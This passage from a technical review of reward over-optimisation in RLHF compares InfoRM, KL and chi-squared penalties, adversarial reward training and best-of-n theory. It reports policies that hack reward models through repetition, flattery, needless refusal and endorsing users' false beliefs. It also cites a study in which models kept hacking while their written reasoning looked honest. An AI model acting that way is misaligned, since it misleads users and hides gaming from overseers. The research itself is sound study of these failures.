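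With ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and then climbed sharply. Miao and colleagues used MOP to choose settings. It stayed low when InfoRM's compression weight and the IBL weight γ were both at least 0.1, and the same values gave the best win rates. They also used MOP for early stopping. In two tests with Llama 2, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and stopped when MOP rose did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

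Neither tool works without InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer who wants to monitor an ordinary reward model this way therefore has to train an InfoRM model as well. The GPT-4 check covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, so it provides little evidence about flattery or plausible errors, which might not appear as outliers.

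### InfoRM alone, a KL penalty alone, and both

Miao and colleagues trained each policy on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, then had GPT-4 compare the policies separately on each kind of prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons the first-named method won and the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
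|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary model with KL | Helpfulness | 64.4 / 9.9 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 63.1 / 12.1 |
| InfoRM against ordinary model with KL | Harmlessness | 34.9 / 28.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone | Helpfulness | 28.2 / 24.2 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 31.5 / 28.1 | 25.8 / 20.8 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone | Harmlessness | 39.2 / 16.3 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 43.6 / 17.9 |
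| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL | Helpfulness | 57.0 / 13.0 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 62.4 / 16.8 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL | Harmlessness | 30.0 / 24.2 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM worked far better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts the two were close, but the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was slightly ahead with Llama 3, and with Qwen2.5 it won 37.8% of comparisons to InfoRM's 29.7%. The policy trained with InfoRM still over-optimised on harmlessness prompts, as its win rate against the starting model fell late in training.

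The KL penalty helped on harmlessness prompts and hurt on helpfulness prompts. Against the ordinary Qwen policy without a penalty, InfoRM had won 69.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 5.9%, so the penalty greatly improved that policy. With Llama 3 on helpfulness, InfoRM's lead over the ordinary policy was 20 points without the penalty and 51 points with it, so the penalty did more harm there than the over-optimisation it was meant to prevent. Miao and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight by hand, but they had to use the same weight for both kinds of prompt.

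They did not compare InfoRM directly with InfoRM plus KL, but the lower rows of the table allow an indirect comparison. InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone on both measures, by 15 to 26 points on harmlessness and 3 to 12 on helpfulness. Its lead over InfoRM with KL was only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness, so adding a KL penalty to InfoRM probably helped there. On helpfulness that lead was 34 to 46 points, so the penalty probably hurt.

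The value of a limit also depended on how much hacking there was to prevent. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which reduced the risk of hacking. InfoRM alone beat the ordinary model with KL on harmlessness, by 44.4% to 11.4%. Adding IBL to InfoRM still helped, but the combination led on harmlessness by only 8.7 points, less than with any of the four models under the equal mix.

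These results support combining a better reward model with limits on the policy, with some reservations. The comparisons are between finished policies, GPT-4 judged all of them, and the paper's own method did best. IBL can't be tested separately from InfoRM, so we don't know how much it would help with a different reward model.

### Adversarial training under two KL penalties

Tamber and colleagues varied the reward model and the limit independently. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with an ordinary reward model and with two from their combined adversarial training, at medium and high strength. They used each reward model in two runs, with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.02. To make the KL weights roughly comparable across reward models, they rescaled the rewards using the starting policy's responses.

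Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies on about 1,770 prompts from two chat benchmarks, judging each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained policy won and lost against the starting policy.

| Reward model | KL weight 0.01 | KL weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5 / 39.2 | 52.5 / 40.3 |
| Adversarially trained, medium | 57.5 / 38.4 | 55.4 / 37.4 |
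| Adversarially trained, high | 57.7 / 37.3 | 55.1 / 37.1 |

In direct comparisons, the policies from the adversarially trained reward models beat those from the ordinary one by about 46% to 43% at the lower KL weight and 46% to 39% at the higher one. The differences are small but statistically significant across prompts. However, each setting had only one training run, so the differences could partly reflect variation between runs.

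A more robust reward model mattered slightly more here when the limit was tight, whereas in the five-output example it mattered most when the limit was loose. Doubling the KL weight cut the ordinary policy's lead over the starting policy by 4.1 points, but cut the leads of the two policies from adversarially trained reward models by only 1.1 and 2.4. Both penalties may have been strong enough to prevent serious over-optimisation, in which case the comparison mainly shows how much each policy improved for a limited amount of drift. The policies from the adversarially trained models also drifted less per token, and the stronger the adversarial training, the less they drifted. They improved more while drifting less, which is consistent with the ordinary reward model rewarding changes that did not help.

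The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary one, but the policy trained with it was better. This is another case in which results on fixed pairs did not predict policy quality well.

All three reward models gave better results with the looser KL penalty, so neither penalty was too loose for a single pass over the prompts. Tamber and colleagues did not train any policy without a penalty or track quality during training. Their results show that a better-trained reward model still helps when there is a KL penalty, but not whether it could replace the penalty.

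### When a limit makes the reward model more accurate

A method applied to the policy can also affect how accurate the reward model is in use, without changing the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies a penalty on large gradients during policy training, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. It compares this penalty with no regularisation, a KL penalty, and a KL penalty whose reference model is updated along with the policy. The policies had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the team tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each size.

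Without regularisation, reinforcement learning usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. To check that gradient regularisation did not depend on one particular reward model, the team repeated the whole process, including reward model training, twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the method remained robust. Strong regularisation could keep the policy to responses that a weak reward model scored more accurately than those in its own training distribution.

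How accurate a reward model remains under optimisation therefore depends on both the model and how the policy is trained. Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation results are also consistent with this, because most of their gain came from moving the KL reference. When an experiment changes both the reward model and the limit on the policy, researchers can attribute the gain to either one only if they also test each change alone.

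### Choosing and adjusting the limit

The best signal for setting a limit is an outside judgement of the policy's responses, but few developers can collect one at every step. They can instead track an easily computed signal continuously and check it at a few checkpoints against judgements from people or a model from an unrelated family. KL divergence is the easiest signal to compute, but it does not measure where the reward model is accurate. A count of tokens that the preference data do not support is a better guide to this. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, this count rose sharply when ordinary methods began to over-optimise. Developers who have an InfoRM model can use MOP for a similar purpose. Results from constrained PPO showed that the proxy reward is an unsuitable signal.

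Different prompts may need different limits. Miao and colleagues' results suggest using a stronger KL penalty for harmlessness prompts than for helpfulness prompts, although they did not test this. Harmlessness prompts may need a stronger penalty partly because refusing is an easy way to earn a high harmlessness score.

Evidence that the reward model still ranks the current policy's responses correctly is a better reason to loosen the limit than a higher benchmark score. To get this evidence, a developer can sample pairs of responses from the latest checkpoint, have people compare them, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. With 100 labelled pairs, the standard error is between four and five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop as large as the one Dai and colleagues found between supported and unsupported responses. Human labels are noisier than a gold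 model's, so a real test would need more pairs. If accuracy has not fallen, the developer can lower τ or make the current policy the new reference model, then continue training. If it has fallen, the developer can add the same pairs to the next round of reward model training. The case for a tight KL limit is weaker from the start where a program can reliably check the answer.

Response length, repeated openings and the variety of responses are worth watching during training along with KL divergence, because known forms of hacking often show up there first. A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide, and a KL penalty may make it worse. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an open-source reproduction of earlier reward-hacking experiments. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine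 attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the penalty also covered the reasoning text and kept it close to what the reference model would have written. The runs without a penalty showed more emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task on which it was learned, so dropping the penalty was not a clear improvement. A developer who uses a KL penalty should check what the policy's answers do, even when its reasoning looks honest.

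## Whether better reward training could be enough

Limits on the policy block improvements as well as exploitation, so it would be better to have a reward model that needs no such limit. The argument that training could produce one runs as follows:

1. Over-optimisation comes from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.
2. Training can make those errors small.
3. Small errors leave an optimiser little to exploit.
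4. Developers can therefore optimise against the reward model without limiting the policy.

### When the labels are wrong

The first premise is that distribution shift causes over-optimisation, an explanation that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also gives. But the preference labels can be wrong, and a reward model that predicts wrong labels perfectly still rewards the wrong behaviour.

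Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer a response that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the endorsement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective then multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.41/τ). If the reference model endorses the mistake 30% of the time, this policy does so 39% of the time with τ = 1 and 96% of the time with τ = 0.1. Optimisation therefore amplifies the raters' mild bias even though the reward model predicts their choices accurately.

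In general, Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of endorsement changes by

Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z(x),

where A is 1 for a response that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. The covariance, and the average Z(x) of exp(r/τ), are over the reference model's responses. Endorsement therefore becomes more common if the responses with very high scores contain more than their share of it.

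This is not guaranteed even if most raters favour endorsement. Suppose endorsements beat nine corrections out of ten with probability 0.55, but lose to the tenth, an excellent one, with probability 0.99. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28, so corrections have the higher average score, and strong optimisation would find the excellent one. These results assume unlimited preference data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Real data meet neither condition exactly, but the mechanism doesn't require them to.

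Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

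The 30–40% figure describes reward models, not raters. Some of the reward models may have failed to recognise the correct answer, which better training could fix. But human preference data also favour agreement with the user, so the labels probably account for part of the figure. Collecting more labels may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* points out that shared working conditions may bias raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree would not reveal the bias.

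A defender of the argument can reply that biased labels are a separate problem with separate remedies. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that deducts just enough reward from endorsements to stop optimisation from making them more common. In the example with a 60% preference, the deduction is 0.41 points. They have not tested the correction in training, and it needs a detector for endorsement, whose errors a policy could exploit. The reply is fair, but it adds the premise that the labels reflect what developers want.

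### How small the errors can get

Most of the methods in the earlier sections reduce reward model errors, but the evidence that training can remove enough of them to prevent over-optimisation is much weaker. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the behaviours a policy had exploited, and a new policy still over-optimised it. Adversarial search with two reward models tends to miss the errors that both models make.

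Whether a reward model's errors count as small also depends on how they are measured. Researchers usually average them over responses from the reference model or a similar source, and this average can be tiny even when a few errors are very large. Wahi's five-output proxy, for instance, is wrong by only 0.054 on average over the base policy's outputs, but by 0.90 on the output that unlimited optimisation selects.

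### Small average errors and large losses

A more extreme example shows that a reward model can be accurate on average and still give its highest score to a worthless response. Suppose a reference model gives a good answer, worth 0.9, one time in ten, and otherwise almost always gives an ordinary answer, worth 0.5. The reward model scores both correctly. But one response in 10,000 is worth 0, and the reward model gives it a score of 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, and the reward model correctly ranks 99.9% of the pairs that differ in true quality. A test set of 1,000 random pairs has an 82% chance of containing no overrated response.

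The table gives the average true reward under best-of-n sampling, and shows what happens if retraining corrects nine in ten of the overrated responses.

| n | One response in 10,000 overrated | One in 100,000 overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| 10,000 | 0.331 | 0.814 |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.331 |

After retraining, true reward takes about ten times as many samples to fall by the same amount, but it still eventually falls to zero.

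Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result of this kind. Let ε² be the average squared error over the reference model's responses. Compared with a good competing policy, best-of-n falls short by at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough. R is the highest possible reward. C measures how well the reference model covers the competitor's responses. It is the average, over those responses, of the competitor's probability divided by the reference model's. In the example, a policy that always gives the good answer has C = 10.

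As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε allows n to be four times as large without changing the second term, but for best-of-n this adds only about 1.4 nats of KL divergence.

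The proof assumes bounded rewards, which is reasonable for language models because a length limit leaves only finitely many responses to score. It is less certain that the worst case tells us much about the typical one. The large losses arise when the reward model overrates rare responses enough to rank them at the top. As Wahi notes, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score can have a large average error and do no harm. Only experiments can show which of these cases real reward models resemble. On grade-school mathematics problems, Huang, Block and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n grew, which is consistent with the theorem.

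*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) considers unlimited optimisation over a finite set of outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1. If people value no outcome at exactly 1 and do not value all outcomes equally, misjudging a single outcome can be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which optimisation drives the true value to its minimum. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a test would have to guarantee that fewer than one setting in a million is misjudged.

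If people do value some outcomes at exactly 1, the same catastrophe requires the agent to misjudge all of those outcomes and one more, provided there are at least three different values overall. A language model has so many possible responses that no training process could guarantee zero errors among them. But the theorem shows only that a catastrophic error is possible, not that training is likely to produce one, and no real policy optimises without limit.

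### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward, and hackable otherwise. They prove that if the available policies include all small variations around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same reward or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds among policies with nearly the highest proxy reward.

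Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response gets a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

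The result is weaker if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for such a set, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* adds a missing condition, that the policies' behaviour must not vary along only a single line. They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, because cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always is better than cleaning only the attic, yet earns less proxy reward.

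Language models normally sample their responses at random, so they resemble the second robot more than the first. But the main theorem does not strictly apply to them either, because a network with billions of parameters can represent only a tiny part of the space of possible policies, and not every small variation around any one policy. Skalse and colleagues leave such cases partly open.

A bigger limitation is that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies wrongly, even if no training run would move from one to the other. The three-response proxy is therefore hackable, even though fully optimising it leads to the best response. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* discusses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is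 hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference model. By that standard the three-response proxy is not hackable, but Wahi's is, because maximising it lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.10.

The argument that better reward training could be enough is strongest under the looser definition, which allows a reward model to make errors as long as the responses it scores highest are good. But a low average error doesn't show that those responses are good, because they may be so rare before optimisation that they barely affect the average.

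### Limits on the policy can fail too

The case against relying on reward training alone would be stronger if limits on the policy were dependable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty is not dependable when the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

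Suppose the probability that a response from the original policy scores above t is 1/t³. Moving 1% of responses to scores above 1,000 raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. Moving only 0.001% of them to scores above a million also raises the average by at least 10 points, but with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes in either case, since nearly all the responses are the same as before. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), both changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

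A language model has a finite set of possible responses, so its reward scores cannot have a truly heavy tail, but they could resemble one over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 ordinary responses were roughly normally distributed, though scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points. The search was not exhaustive, and the reward models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

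Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward eventually grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality has no upper bound. In practice, errors probably aren't independent of true quality. In one of their counterexamples, only responses of middling quality have errors, so selecting for an extreme proxy score mostly finds middling responses whose errors raised their scores. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, are more optimistic about light tails, finding that dependence does not change the nature of the effect. But they also find a case of over-optimisation with heavy-tailed errors.

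Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophic result, but a KL limit still gives only weak protection. Wahi shows that if the errors span a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most M√(KL/2). For M = 1, this maximum change is 0.1 at a KL of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 1, as large as the whole range of errors, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) also proves that KL penalties can be too weak when a policy learns from a fixed set of preferences. It instead uses the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's responses. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. If the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in 100, KL is 4.6 nats and χ² is about 50. If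 the reference model gives that response one time in 10,000, KL only doubles to 9.2, but χ² rises to about 5,000. A χ² penalty is therefore much larger for rare responses, where errors can be large even when the average error is small.

### How tight the limit should be

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the χ² penalty when choosing among sampled responses. If τ is now the weight of that penalty, their method's shortfall is at most a constant times

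ε√C + τC + ε²/τ,

once the number of samples is large enough. Unlike the bound for best-of-n, this one does not get worse as the number of samples grows further. The term τC is the cost of being too strict. It is largest when the good responses are ones the reference model rarely gives. The term ε²/τ is the cost of being too lenient, since a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

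The sum is smallest at τ = ε/√C. In the example with one overrated response in 10,000, ε is 0.01 and C is 10, so the best weight is about 0.003. Correcting nine in ten of the overrated responses lowers the best weight to 0.001, but it reaches zero only if ε does. A developer who kept the old weight after this correction would lose some of the benefit of the better reward model.

The same paper proves that better selection cannot make up for a poor reward model. For any method of choosing responses, there are cases where it falls short by at least ¼ε√C. Only a more accurate reward model or better coverage by the reference model can lower this bound. In these worst cases, neither limiting the policy nor improving the reward is enough on its own.

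Optimisation is always limited in practice, because every training run ends and best-of-n draws a finite number of samples. If a developer plans only mild optimisation, such as best-of-16, a good reward model may well need no further protection. For longer runs, the theorems and the combined training results both support loosening the limit as the reward model improves, but not removing it.

Better reward training can still delay over-optimisation and raise the quality a policy reaches before it sets in, though this is a weaker claim than the original argument. In the example, correcting nine in ten of the overrated responses raised peak true reward only from 0.894 to 0.899, because the original policy was already close to the maximum of 0.9. The larger benefit was a slower decline after the peak. A developer who misjudged when to stop and continued to n = 1,000 would have lost less than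 0.01 from the peak instead of 0.08.
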